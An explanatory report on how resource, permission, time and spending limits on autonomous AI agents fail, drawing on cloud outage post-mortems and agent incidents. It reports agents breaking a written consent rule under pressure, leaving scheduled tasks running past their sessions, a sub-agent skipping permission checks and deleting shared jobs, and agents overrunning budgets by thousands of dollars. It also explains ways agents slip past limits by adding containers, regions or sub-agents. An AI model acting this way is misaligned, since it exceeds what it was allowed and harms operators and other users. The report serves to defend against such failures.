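# Configuration errors and the reliability of resource limits on autonomous AI agents

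## What is a resource limit on an AI agent, and what counts as its failure?

A resource limit on an AI agent is a machine-enforced rule that bounds what the agent may use. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The tools are ordinary programs that, for example, run code, fetch web pages or send commands to a cloud provider. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries describe an agent in much the same way in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), as a model joined to external tools, data sources and memory that operates "without continuous human intervention".

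No person checks each step an agent takes, so operators rely on limits for part of the supervision. There are four kinds. Compute limits cap the processors, memory and machines an agent can occupy, usually through a quota, which is the maximum amount allowed to an account, project or process. Permissions determine which operations the agent may perform and on whose data. Network limits determine which outside addresses it may contact. Spending limits cap how much money it may use. Few operators build these limits specially for AI. They mostly restrict the agent's account with the quotas, access policies, firewalls and budgets that cloud companies already offered to human customers.

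### One tool call, four checks

Suppose a transport planner asks an agent to analyse a year of ticket data on a rented cloud machine. Halfway through, the machine runs out of memory. The agent calls a tool that asks the provider to start a bigger machine, with 32 processors. Four checks apply to that call, and different programs carry them out.

The request first has to leave the sandbox, the isolated computing environment where the agent runs. An outbound network control uses a firewall or gateway to check the destination against a list of addresses that the sandbox may contact. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a much stricter architecture for agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The agent can reach only its own language model over the internet, and every action goes through a gateway. Under this design, the planner's agent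 would get its new machine only if the gateway passed the request on.

When a request arrives with credentials, the provider looks up what their holder may do. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, describes how its own services do this. The code gathers every stored policy that applies to the request, which it refuses by default. It permits the operation only if at least one policy explicitly allows it and none explicitly denies it. The default refusal does not apply to the account's root user, who has full access.

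The next limit is the compute quota. AWS sets a default maximum on the virtual processors that an account can rent in each region, and according to *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a launch that would exceed it fails. If the planner's quota is 64 virtual processors and the account already runs 40, a request for 32 more fails. The check needs two numbers, the current count and the maximum. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* shows them side by side in columns headed "Used" and "Hard". Kubernetes rejects a request that would exceed a quota with the error "403 Forbidden" and a message naming the constraint it would have broken.

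Spending is harder to limit. The cost of a new machine depends on how long it runs, so it is unknown when the agent makes the request, and the spending is recorded only later. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. An operator can turn a budget into a spending cap by tying it to a policy that denies new resources once spending reaches a set amount. But a machine that costs $20 an hour can run up $240 between two updates 12 hours apart, and the policy does not shut down a machine that is already running.

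Each of these limits has a stored policy (the list, the permission statement, the maximum, the sum) and an enforcement point, the component that allows or refuses a request when it is made. Limits on quantities also need a meter to count what the agent has used. A plain permission or a list of addresses needs no meter, because past use does not affect whether a request is allowed.

The separation between these parts matters in practice. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for agents, places a proxy between the agent and the language model. The proxy counts every request and every output token (a word or a fragment of one, the unit in which providers bill) and rejects any request that would exceed a limit, so the meter and the enforcement point are one program. Google Cloud separates them in Service Control, which performs such checks for its services. A service requests a decision before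 an operation and reports the usage afterward, and it may hold reports for up to five seconds to send them in batches. It may also reuse an earlier decision for 60 seconds. Policy changes take about another 60 seconds to spread, and Google warns that callers must not rely on having the latest version. An operator who tightens a policy can therefore expect the old one to stay in effect for a minute or two.

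Engineers can shorten this metering lag, the time between the use of a resource and its appearance in the count, but it is hard to eliminate. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, point out that the number of tokens a model call consumes is known only once the call has ended, so a monitor can refuse the next call but cannot stop a large one under way. In one of their trials, the monitor halted a runaway agent after it had used 56,000 tokens, 40 per cent over its budget of 40,000. The limit did act, but whether that counts as a success depends on what the operator needed. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a software library for controlling agents, reduces such overruns by capping the length of each response at the remaining budget.

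### Alerts and instructions are not limits

People often treat a budget alert as a limit, but it only sends a message. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a form that offers a choice between "Alerts only" and "Spend cap enforcement". With enforcement, Google pauses new use of the chosen service when estimated costs exceed the budget, whereas with alerts only, spending continues until someone reads the message and acts, which may take a while at night. Both are called budgets, so an operator can easily set up an alert and believe it is a cap.

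The other is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "do not spend more than $50". Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement, in contrast to hard enforcement, where an outside monitor halts the agent regardless of what the agent does. They cite earlier research in which language models often exceeded tight token budgets stated in the prompt.

Sikaroudi tested how often an agent breaks a written rule under pressure. The test used 50 airline customer-service tasks and a rule that the agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. When the agent first asked for confirmation, simulated customers impatiently told it to get on with the task. Agents that had the rule only in their instructions made changes without a "yes" in roughly a quarter of runs (29 of 128 with the model Claude Haiku 5.5, and 13 of 50 with the older gpt-4.1). With cooperative customers, the Haiku agent never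 broke the rule in the full run. A second version of the agent could not see the tools for changing bookings until the customer had said yes, and it never broke the rule even under pressure. That result is less informative than the written rule's failure rate, because the same keyword test both unlocked the tools and defined a breach. The rule concerned consent, not the use of resources, so the numbers do not transfer directly to a spending instruction, though research on token budgets gives little reason to expect better there.

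An instruction still has its uses, because an agent that knows its budget can plan around it. It just has no enforcement point.

### Two directions of failure

A limit can fail by blocking a request it should allow or by allowing one it should block. In the planner's case, the provider might refuse the 32-processor machine even though the account is well under its quota, or it might grant 500 such machines when the planner's employer meant to allow two.

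People notice a wrongful block almost immediately because work stops, an error message appears, and somebody complains. In June 2025, a quota policy with blank fields reached Google's quota checks and caused a worldwide outage, which customers could detect without monitoring tools. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Google's report that engineers had added the failing code two weeks earlier and that it had not run during the rollout.

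Wrongful passes go unnoticed for the same reason. If the planner's agent requests 32 processors, it gets the same answer whether the quota is 64, mistyped as 64,000, or missing altogether. Only a request above the intended maximum would reveal the error, and an agent that behaves normally may not make one for months. Until then, the operator has a silent failure, meaning a limit that has stopped working without any visible sign.

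Even when an agent finally makes a request that should have been blocked, it may leave little trace, because the agent encounters no error. In the first of Sikaroudi's runs under pressure, the agent broke the confirmation rule in 13 tasks, but the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of them because the bookings ended up as the customer wanted. Overspending at least shows up on an invoice, while access to files the agent shouldn't be able to read does not.

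Complaints are a poor guide to how often limits fail, because nobody complains about a rule that is too loose. They probably also make the settings looser over time, since each wrongful block gives somebody a reason to relax a rule. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario of this kind, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and never reviews the permissions.

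Whether a missing setting blocks an agent or leaves it without a limit depends on the default. If nobody writes a permission policy for the agent, AWS refuses its requests, and someone notices the mistake within minutes. Kubernetes enforces a quota only in the parts of a system where an administrator has created one, so if the administrator forgets, the agent has no quota.

### Three causes

A US government glossary, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, defines failure as the inability of a system or component "to perform its required functions". The word "required" is ambiguous for limits, because a limit may do exactly what its stored policy requires and still not do what the operator wanted.

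A configuration error is a wrong, missing or misunderstood setting. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar agent that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user making the request. The enforcement point correctly lets through what the policy permits, so nothing has failed when measured against the policy. It is better to judge failure by what the operator meant to allow, even though this makes failures harder to count, because operators seldom write down their intentions as precisely as their policies.

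In a software fault, the code fails to enforce a correctly set limit. Version 0.0.3 of Concordat let an application set a budget in dollars but kept the agent running after the budget had reached zero, however carefully the user had chosen the settings. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version.

Finally, an agent may get past a limit that is correctly set and correctly coded, so the Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to assess how well their agents can evade security measures. Evasion is more a problem of the agent's behaviour than of the limit's reliability, and it calls for other methods of study. The distinction is not always clear. For example, an agent that does damage using an overly broad permission has not evaded a limit, because someone gave it that permission.

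Configuration errors and software faults also combine. The blank fields in Google's policy were a configuration error, but they caused harm because the code lacked error handling for them.

### When the check itself breaks

When the server that holds the policy or the count is down, the enforcement point gets no answer. Its designers must decide in advance how it handles requests in that case. The limit fails open if the enforcement point lets requests through, and fails closed if it refuses them.

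For one of its quota functions, Google Cloud requires that a program asking for quota "must fail-open" when the server returns any of four kinds of error. Google may send such errors on purpose, so that no service comes to depend on the quota system being up. This is reasonable for a provider that wants to keep its customers running, but anyone relying on the quota to contain an agent loses that limit for as long as the fault lasts. For Google's general policy check, a program that meets a server error should instead keep using its last stored answer for much longer than the usual 60 seconds.

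A limit fails safe when a broken check moves the system to the state that does least harm. That often means refusing requests, but not always. Suppose the permission service breaks and refuses everything, and the planner's agent, having finished its analysis, asks to shut down the 32-processor machine. A refusal leaves the machine running and adding charges, so the safe course is to let the request through. The US standards body NIST lets each organisation decide which state its systems should fail to, and its security control on the subject, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Fail in Known State*, has a blank for the answer. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends a default of stopping and referring the matter to a human reviewer whenever the situation is uncertain, though this may leave machines the agent has already rented still running.

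All of these arrangements depend on detecting that the check has broken. A configuration error doesn't break the check. The enforcement point reads a valid policy that allows the request, so a design that fails closed lets it through, just as one that fails open would.

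## How do compute quotas fail?

Cloud companies publish post-mortems of their worst outages, and three of these describe a limit on computing resources that failed. Two are from Google, about outages in December 2020 and June 2025, and one is from Cloudflare, about an outage in November 2025. No AI agent played a part in any of these outages, but an agent that rents machines or storage sends its requests through the same kind of program. On Google's cloud, it sends them through the same program that crashed in 2025.

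All three limits blocked requests they should have allowed. There is much less evidence about limits that let too much through, and most of it comes from product documentation and a few incidents with agents.

### Google, June 2025: a policy with blank fields

Google runs a copy of Service Control, the program that checks permissions and quotas for its cloud services, in every region. Each copy reads its policies from a database in the same region. Quotas apply worldwide, so a change in one database spreads to all the others almost at once.

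On 29 May 2025, Google released code for an additional quota check. According to the company's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, engineers released the code one region at a time so that any fault would show up in a small part of the network first. This precaution had no effect because the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. The code had no error handling for missing values, and engineers had not put it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few internal projects before anyone else gets it. Google thinks a flag would have exposed the fault in testing. The engineers had, however, built a "red-button" to turn off the check.

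At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases and reached every region within seconds. Service Control read the policy, tried to use a value that did not exist, and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. In a preliminary statement, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), Google attributed the outage to "an invalid automated quota update", so the blank fields probably came from a program rather than a person.

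Google released new code slowly but new policies quickly, and a fault in the code did no harm until a new policy triggered it. btw.media's *One policy, every region* argues that the bug was narrow and the real failure was architectural. That seems right. Missing error handling is a common mistake, and it caused an outage in every region only because the policy reached all of them before anyone could see its effect in one.

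Engineers began work within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. They had the red button ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere after 40. Smaller regions then began to recover. In us-central1, one of the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control all read their policies from the database at the same time and overloaded it. Service Control did not use randomised exponential backoff, which programs usually use to avoid such a rush. With backoff, a program waits about twice as long after each failed attempt, with a random variation, so that requests spread out. The engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and send some traffic to other databases, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

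The preliminary statement puts the length of the outage at three hours, while Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a page from an outage-tracking service, puts it at 7 hours and 27 minutes. The figures probably differ because some Google products recovered long after Service Control did.

Machines that customers had already rented mostly kept running, as btw.media notes, but customers' calls to inspect, change or scale them often failed. If the transport planner's agent had been working that morning, it could not have rented another machine, and the planner might have been unable to shut down the one it already had. Some customers also lost their monitoring, which ran on Google's cloud too, and Google's own status page was down for about the first hour. A quota check that rejects every request can therefore prevent the operator from controlling an agent, as well as prevent the agent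 from getting new resources.

Google promised to spread policy data gradually, put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags, add the missing backoff, and split Service Control into separate modules that fail open. The promise to fail open does not distinguish quota checks from the permission checks that Service Control also performs, though Google presumably does not mean to let unauthorised requests through. For quotas, failing open means that customers and their agents should be able to keep working during a similar fault, but with no quota enforced. Whether that is the right choice depends on what the quota is for.

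### Google, December 2020: a meter stuck at zero

The earlier outage started with an error in the usage count rather than in the quota policy. Google's User ID Service keeps a unique identifier for every Google account and handles the credentials that keep people logged in. It stores its data in a database spread over many machines, which use the Paxos protocol to agree on each update. One machine, the leader, writes the changes. Like other services inside Google, the User ID Service has a storage quota that an automated system adjusts.

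In October 2020, Google engineers registered the User ID Service with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place. Those parts incorrectly reported that the service was using no storage. The error had no effect for about two months because Google had set a grace period before enforcing the new quotas. When the grace period ended on 14 December, the quota system acted on the false figure and, according to IT World Canada, reduced the storage available to the service's database.

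The leader could then no longer write. Within minutes, most of the data that other machines read was out of date. As a security measure, the User ID Service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, so people could not log in to Gmail, YouTube or Google's cloud. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they "did not cover the scenario of zero reported load for a single service", according to the incident report quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020). A service with hundreds of millions of users cannot have zero load, so a simple plausibility test would have caught the error.

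The outage lasted 47 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*. According to the timeline in GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020), the quota fell at 11:43 UTC, and by 12:08 engineers had found the cause and a possible fix. At 12:22 they switched off quota enforcement in one data centre, and five minutes later in all of them. Error rates were back to normal at 12:33.

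The outage affected GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. GitLab could not report the problem through Google's support system, because that required a Google login. Google estimated that the outage affected about 15 per cent of requests to its storage service, but GitLab believed its own share was much higher, since nearly all of its requests needed authentication. An average failure rate may therefore be a poor guide to what a particular customer experiences. SiliconANGLE reports that almost all programs running on Google's cloud were also unable to send measurements to its monitoring service. An operator who watched an agent through those measurements would have seen no new data.

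In this outage, Google's system used the reported usage to set the maximum, so a reading of zero lowered the maximum and blocked legitimate use. A meter stuck at zero has the opposite effect on an ordinary quota, which has a fixed maximum. If the planner's quota is 64 virtual processors and the meter always reports none in use, every request for up to 64 more succeeds, however many the agent already has. The quota would not limit the agent's total use, and the fault would probably not lead to a post-mortem.

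### Cloudflare, November 2025: a file that outgrew its maximum

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. Its Bot Management software uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model reads a list of features, which are traits that help to tell bots from people. Because bots change quickly, Cloudflare generates a new list every five minutes and sends it to all its machines. To save time and prevent runaway memory use, the software reserves memory in advance for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 it was using.

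At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that generates the list. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change was part of an effort to make the database's own limits more precise, so that one user's bad query would not affect other users. It also let users see information about some underlying tables that the database had hidden from them before. The query behind the feature list asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying which database the table was in. It now returned duplicates, and the list grew past 200 entries. (Cloudflare writes that the file roughly doubled, which does not quite square with 60 features in use unless the list normally held more than that.)

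The software detected that the list was too long. But the programmers had written that step as if it could not fail, so the program stopped instead of handling the error. From 11:28, when the change reached customers' traffic, visitors to many websites saw an error page.

Cloudflare took about three hours to fix the main problem, partly because the fault was intermittent. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and each new list was good or bad depending on which part of the database had handled the query, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. The team first suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time. At 14:24 they stopped generating new lists automatically, and by 14:30 they had put a good one in place everywhere. The last services recovered at 17:06.

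Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which did not crash on the long list. It gave every request a score of zero, which marks a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away many human visitors. Websites that didn't use the scores were unaffected. The fallback score determined whether the software blocked too much or too little. If it had been a score typical of humans, the software would have let every bot through, and customers might have taken much longer to notice.

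Cloudflare's software correctly enforced its limit by rejecting the long list, but it could have kept using the previous list and raised an alarm instead of rejecting web traffic. Cloudflare has since said it will check configuration files from its own systems as carefully as input from users.

### What three wrongful blocks can show

Each of the three failures occurred in a different part of a limit. In June 2025 the stored policy was faulty, and in December 2020 the meter was faulty. At Cloudflare the maximum was sensible and the count was correct, but the enforcement point mishandled the result. An operator who checked only the value of the maximum would have missed all three faults.

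The three post-mortems all describe limits that blocked too much, but they are almost no evidence of how often that happens compared with limits letting too much through. Post-mortems are as one-sided as complaints, since companies write them when customers suffer. We would expect all three to describe wrongful blocks even if limits wrongly let usage through far more often.

How quota failures are repaired may matter more for agents than the failures themselves. Google ended both of its outages by turning off a quota check. That was sensible, since millions of people were waiting, but a quota isn't enforced while its check is off. The 2020 quota applied to an internal Google service, so no customer relied on it to limit an agent, but the check turned off in 2025 was part of the program that enforces customers' quotas. An operator who relies on a provider's quota to limit an agent should therefore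 expect that limit to be weakest just after a large outage, when the provider is focused on restoring service.

### Blank, zero and unlimited

Google's blank fields caused a crash. In many other systems a blank field means that there is no limit, and nothing crashes.

Agents often run in containers, isolated packages that share a machine with other programs. Kubernetes lets an operator set a memory limit for each container but doesn't require one. According to its documentation, a container without a limit can use all the memory on its machine, unless an administrator has set a default for that part of the system. Docker, another widely used program for running containers, also doesn't limit memory or processor use unless the operator sets a limit.

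Zero means different things in different systems. A maximum of zero in a Kubernetes quota forbids the resource, while zero in Docker's CPU setting means no limit. An engineer who knows one system and types zero in the other gets the reverse of what they wanted.

A quota can also fail to count everything it should. When a Kubernetes quota covers processors or memory, the system rejects any new container whose settings don't specify how much it needs. For temporary disk space, the system accepts such containers but the quota doesn't count them. If an administrator allows the planner's agent 100 gigabytes of temporary disk space in total, and the agent starts a container whose settings don't mention disk space, the quota's used figure won't include that container.

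Correcting a mistaken quota does not undo its effects either. Kubernetes checks a quota when somebody creates something new, so lowering the maximum does not stop existing containers. If the planner's employer discovers that the mistake let the agent start 500 containers and cuts the quota to two, the agent can start no more, but those already running continue until someone stops them.

### Limits on a part when the agent can add parts

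A compute quota applies to a unit, such as a container, project, account or region, so it limits an agent's total use only if the agent cannot get more units. For example, if each container is limited to 4 processors and an agent is allowed to start containers, it can start 20 and use 80 processors even though all 20 limits are working correctly.

The same multiplication happens at larger scales. Amazon counts virtual processors separately in each region, so an employer who takes a quota of 64 for the total has allowed 640 if the account can use ten regions at that quota. Google Cloud sets most quotas per project, and each new project comes with its own. A Kubernetes quota covers one namespace, a named section of the system, and a new namespace starts without a quota.

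A compute quota can fail because of a configuration error in which the system counts a different unit from the one the operator had in mind, such as each container instead of the whole job. An agent can then exceed the intended limit without looking for extra capacity. Human programmers routinely split a job over several containers and place copies in different regions in case one fails, and an agent that has learned from them will tend to do both.

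Operators can close this gap by withholding permission to create new units, for example by denying the agent every region but one, or by setting the limit one level up. Linux, which runs on most cloud machines, arranges programs in nested groups, and a limit on a group applies to everything inside it, including any subgroups that programs add later. This works as long as new programs start inside the group. If the agent asks a separate service on the machine to start a container, the container may run outside the group, where the limit doesn't apply.

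### Time limits and the things that outlast them

A time limit requires a stored starting time and deadline. Small home-made setups often keep both in a file in the agent's own working folder, because that is the easiest place to put them. Suppose a script records when an agent started and stops it after two hours. The disk fills up, and the agent clears old files out of the folder, including the one with the starting time. Depending on its code, the script may then stop the agent at once or start counting again from zero, which would let the agent run past its two-hour limit.

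A deadline is safer outside the sandbox, under an account whose settings the agent cannot change. Kubernetes offers this for jobs, which are tasks that run to completion. An operator can set a deadline for a job, and Kubernetes stops everything that belongs to the job when the deadline passes. The deadline is optional, and a job without one may run for as long as it takes.

Kubernetes also has a field with the same name for each attempt at the job, and according to its documentation, operators should take care to set the right one. When an attempt runs out of time, Kubernetes counts it as a failure and may start another with the full time limit. By default it retries up to six times, so a one-hour limit on each attempt can allow about seven hours of work.

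A limit on the length of an agent's session does not necessarily end the tasks the agent has started, such as background programs or commands scheduled to run every few minutes, so these can continue after the agent has stopped. *AI Infrastructure Safety*, an online catalogue of agent failures, describes agents that had access to email, files and a command line and readily set up background programs and scheduled tasks with no end condition. In one test, a researcher told two of these agents to reply to each other's messages. They did so for about an hour, until both agents decided to end their own scheduled tasks, so the exchange stopped because of the agents' judgement rather than a time limit.

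### Sub-agents with budgets of their own

Many agents can split up a task and start sub-agents to work on the pieces. If the limit applies to each agent separately, every sub-agent gets a new allowance, and the total grows quickly when sub-agents can start their own sub-agents. For example, if one agent starts five sub-agents, each of those starts five more, and each of those starts another five, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. With a limit of 40,000 tokens each, they can use 6.24 million tokens in total. Monitoring each agent separately will not reveal the problem, because every agent is within its limit.

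A quota on each agent's machine doesn't limit total compute unless the number of agents is also limited. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, and gave each agent its own virtual machine and the group a shared forum. No limit failed in this case, because the researchers chose the number of agents themselves. But a hypothetical cap of 8 processors per machine would have allowed the group 360 in total. In a system where the main agent decides how many helpers to start, the total may be a number that nobody chose.

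A shared budget for the whole group solves the multiplication problem, but the count must then stay accurate when many agents make requests at once. Suppose the planner's account is using 40 of its 64 virtual processors, and two sub-agents each request 16 more at the same moment. If the enforcement point checks both requests before it updates the count, both pass, since 40 + 16 is under 64, and the account ends up with 72. A reliable quota checks and updates the count in a single step, so the second request is checked against a count of 56 and fails. Stored decisions, such as those that Google's services reuse for up to a minute, create a similar gap. The gap matters little when one person is clicking through a web page, but a few dozen agents can send many requests in that time.

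### Agents on shared machines

Users can be within their quotas and still be refused resources. In Kubernetes, an administrator may hand out quotas that add up to more than the machines can supply, and many do so on purpose, because users seldom all need their full share at once. When demand does exceed supply, the system serves whoever comes first. This favours agents over people, because agents work through the night and a program that retries a refused request every second will usually get the next free machine before a person who tries again later. Many agents retrying together can also cause a surge of requests like the one that overloaded Google's database in us-central1. The remedy is the same as it was there, a randomised and growing wait between attempts, preferably set by the operator in the tool rather than left to each agent.

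The best-documented harm from an agent on a shared system was a deletion of jobs, which Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. According to a commentary on the report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of machines that many jobs share) that had very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks. One of the sub-agents then deleted a large number of jobs.

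Anthropic found out through the deletion, because its automated monitoring covered neither this employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this. If so, the sub-agent was not competing for computing power. The company has since introduced controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. As rud.is points out, Anthropic's monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

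A compute quota would not have protected those jobs, because it counts what is running, and each deletion lowers the count. When several users share a quota, deleting someone else's job frees capacity for one's own. An agent that gets a "quota exceeded" error and looks for things to clean up could therefore do the same damage without ill intent. To prevent that, the operator has to restrict which jobs the agent may delete, which a quota cannot do.

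## Do spending caps stop spending?

Spending caps do stop spending, but often only after the agent has exceeded the cap. Providers record costs after usage occurs, so the total checked against the cap is always somewhat out of date. The resulting overspend can range from a few dollars to several thousand, depending on how long the delay lasts and how fast the agent spends.

### From usage record to action

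Suppose the transport planner's agent rents a machine for three hours. The service that runs the machine writes a usage record with the account, the type of machine and the hours. The billing system then prices the record. The price can depend on what else the account has used, because the customer may have discounts, credits or prepaid commitments. A budget program adds up the priced records and compares the total with the amount the planner set. If the total exceeds that amount, the program sends a message or blocks further use.

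Most of the delay occurs before the budget check. Google Cloud typically has actual costs ready within a day, but sometimes takes longer. Cloudaware, a company that collects billing data from several clouds, says in its documentation, *Data Health & Freshness*, that Amazon and Microsoft usually update their billing exports daily and Google several times a day. Some Amazon charges and discounts appear days or weeks after the end of the month.

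AWS refreshes its budgets up to three times a day, but it promises to update the billing data behind them only "at least once per day". A budget that has just refreshed may therefore still show yesterday's costs.

The data company Snowflake calls the delay between consumption and its appearance in a budget the "budget refresh interval". Customers can now shorten it to one hour, but this increases the computing cost of the budget itself, according to Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025).

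A budget alert has the same delay. AWS warns that costs may pass the threshold before the notification goes out and may keep rising after it arrives.

### How far spending runs past a cap

If an agent spends at a steady rate, the amount by which it exceeds a cap is

overshoot = spending rate × (metering lag + time to act).

The metering lag ends when the usage appears in the total compared against the cap, and the time to act runs from then until the spending stops. This may take seconds if a program blocks the account, or a whole night if a person has to read an email first.

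An incident in May 2026 provides numbers for the formula. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbones. On 9 May the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so it could index the network. Its operator had given it a key to an Amazon cloud account, which was due to expire the following week.

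According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated all of them. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The operator stopped the agent after about 24 hours and faced a bill of $6,531.30, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, cautions that all of this rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, because outsiders cannot check the original messages.

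A bill of $6,531 over 24 hours averages about $272 an hour. If a cap had relied on day-old billing data, it would have stopped none of this spending, whether it was set at $10 or $1,000. A 12-hour lag would have allowed about $3,266 of spending beyond the cap, and a ten-minute lag about $45. These figures assume that a program stops the spending as soon as the data show that the cap has been reached. An operator who received a timely alert at midnight but read it eight hours later would have lost another $2,177.

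The key's expiry date also limited spending, but very loosely. If the key had five days left, it would have allowed about $33,000 of spending at the same rate.

An average rate probably understates the overshoot, because the agent kept adding machines. If its hourly spending rose steadily from zero, it reached about $544 by the end, and ten minutes at that rate cost $91. An operator should therefore use the highest rate the agent could reach when applying the formula.

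Two other incidents involved faster spending. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in a single day on Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for language models. An agent in a loop can call the same models just as fast. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant, in which an accounting agent at a financial company kept trying to repair a corrupted record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, costing about $50,000.

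| Incident | Average rate | Overshoot with a 1-minute delay | 10-minute delay | 12-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $272 an hour | $5 | $45 | $3,266 |
| Stolen Bedrock keys | $583 an hour | $10 | $97 | $7,000 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 an hour | $833 | $8,333 | all $50,000 |

Google Cloud advises customers to set a cap slightly below the most they can afford, and the formula gives the margin. If the planner can afford $500, the agent can spend at most $272 an hour, and the cap takes ten minutes to take effect, then the cap should be about $455. But at the accounting agent's rate, the overshoot alone would exceed $8,000, so no setting would keep the bill under $500.

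The operator then needs to limit the rate of spending, and a compute quota can do this for machines. If the DN42 operator's account had had the planner's quota of 64 virtual processors, the agent could have run only one of its five machines in that region, however late the billing data arrived. A maximum number of requests or tokens per minute limits the rate of spending on model calls. Reserving money before each call also avoids the overshoot, because the check no longer depends on billing data.

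### Google's spend caps

Google announced spend caps for its cloud on 28 July 2026. They are in public preview, so customers can already use them but Google may still change them. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) says that when spending reaches the threshold, caps on AI services trigger "within minutes".

Google applies the cap to estimated costs instead of waiting for the final bill. The estimates use list prices and ignore discounts and credits. For a customer with a 20 per cent discount, a $100 cap would therefore trigger early, at about $80 of real cost, which is safer than triggering late. Where Google has no fast estimate for a service, it applies the cap with the usual billing delay.

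Each Google spending cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. The four eligible services are the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. The Gemini API gives programs access to Google's language models, and the two Cloud Run services run code on demand. When a cap triggers, Google still completes requests already in progress, and the customer pays for any spending above the cap.

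According to Nambi, the block stays in place until someone lifts it by hand, which takes one click. The documentation says Google also lifts the block automatically at the start of the next month and sets the count back to zero. If an agent in a loop reaches a $500 cap on the evening of 31 August and nobody stops it, it can start spending another $500 a few hours later.

A cap that is lifted by hand will not trigger again that month unless someone also raises its amount. Suppose the planner's cap triggers on the 10th and a colleague lifts it so that an urgent job can finish. The agent then has no cap for about three weeks. The list of budgets shows the status "Lifted", but nobody has a particular reason to check the list because the agent's requests succeed as usual.

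A company can also lose its caps by reorganising its accounts. If it moves a project to another billing account, Google deletes the project's caps and lifts any block in force. The company has to create the caps again, but whoever moves the project may not know they existed.

### Limits at Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon now has two systems for limiting spending. In the older one, an operator attaches an action to a budget, with the delays described above. Willison (2026) reports in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that Amazon announced the newer one, spend limits, on 16 September 2026. Amazon is still releasing it to a limited number of customers.

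The new limit applies to a whole project. When the project reaches it, AWS stops all of the project's resources, including machines that are already running. Unlike Google, AWS apparently bears the cost of any usage between reaching the limit and the shutdown, which would give it a reason to keep that delay short. It describes the limit as "the most you'll pay per month" and refers to "usage that was not charged" when a customer restarts a paused project.

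Customers can also choose controls that act earlier. AWS can block new resources about seven days before it expects a project to reach its limit, pause idle ones about five days before, and pause the most expensive active ones about four days before. These controls suit costs that rise gradually over a month. The DN42 agent ran up its whole bill in a day, so a forecast would have had little time to trigger them.

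A pause may also do lasting damage. AWS saves copies of the disks before it shuts down an expensive virtual machine, but it cannot pause the reserved capacity that a customised Bedrock model runs on, so it deletes the capacity and the model's weights. The customer then has to train the model again. If a customer leaves a paused project alone for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

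An operator should set the limit before the agent starts work. AWS requires the limit to be at least $20 or a cautious estimate of the month's spending, whichever is higher, and it bases the estimate partly on what is already running. Someone who discovers a runaway agent and tries to set a low limit would therefore first have to stop the agent's machines, which the limit was meant to do.

The daily exports that Cloudaware describes give an idea of the delay on Microsoft's cloud. A company that wrote its own program to shut down resources based on those exports would probably have caught the DN42 agent no sooner than Amazon's older budgets would have.

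OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models, so their caps cover less. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that OpenAI's monthly caps halt access once a customer reaches them, and that Anthropic has similar controls. But Torii (2026), a software vendor, writes that OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and brought them back on 22 July. An operator who changes no settings can therefore still lose a cap if the provider withdraws the feature.

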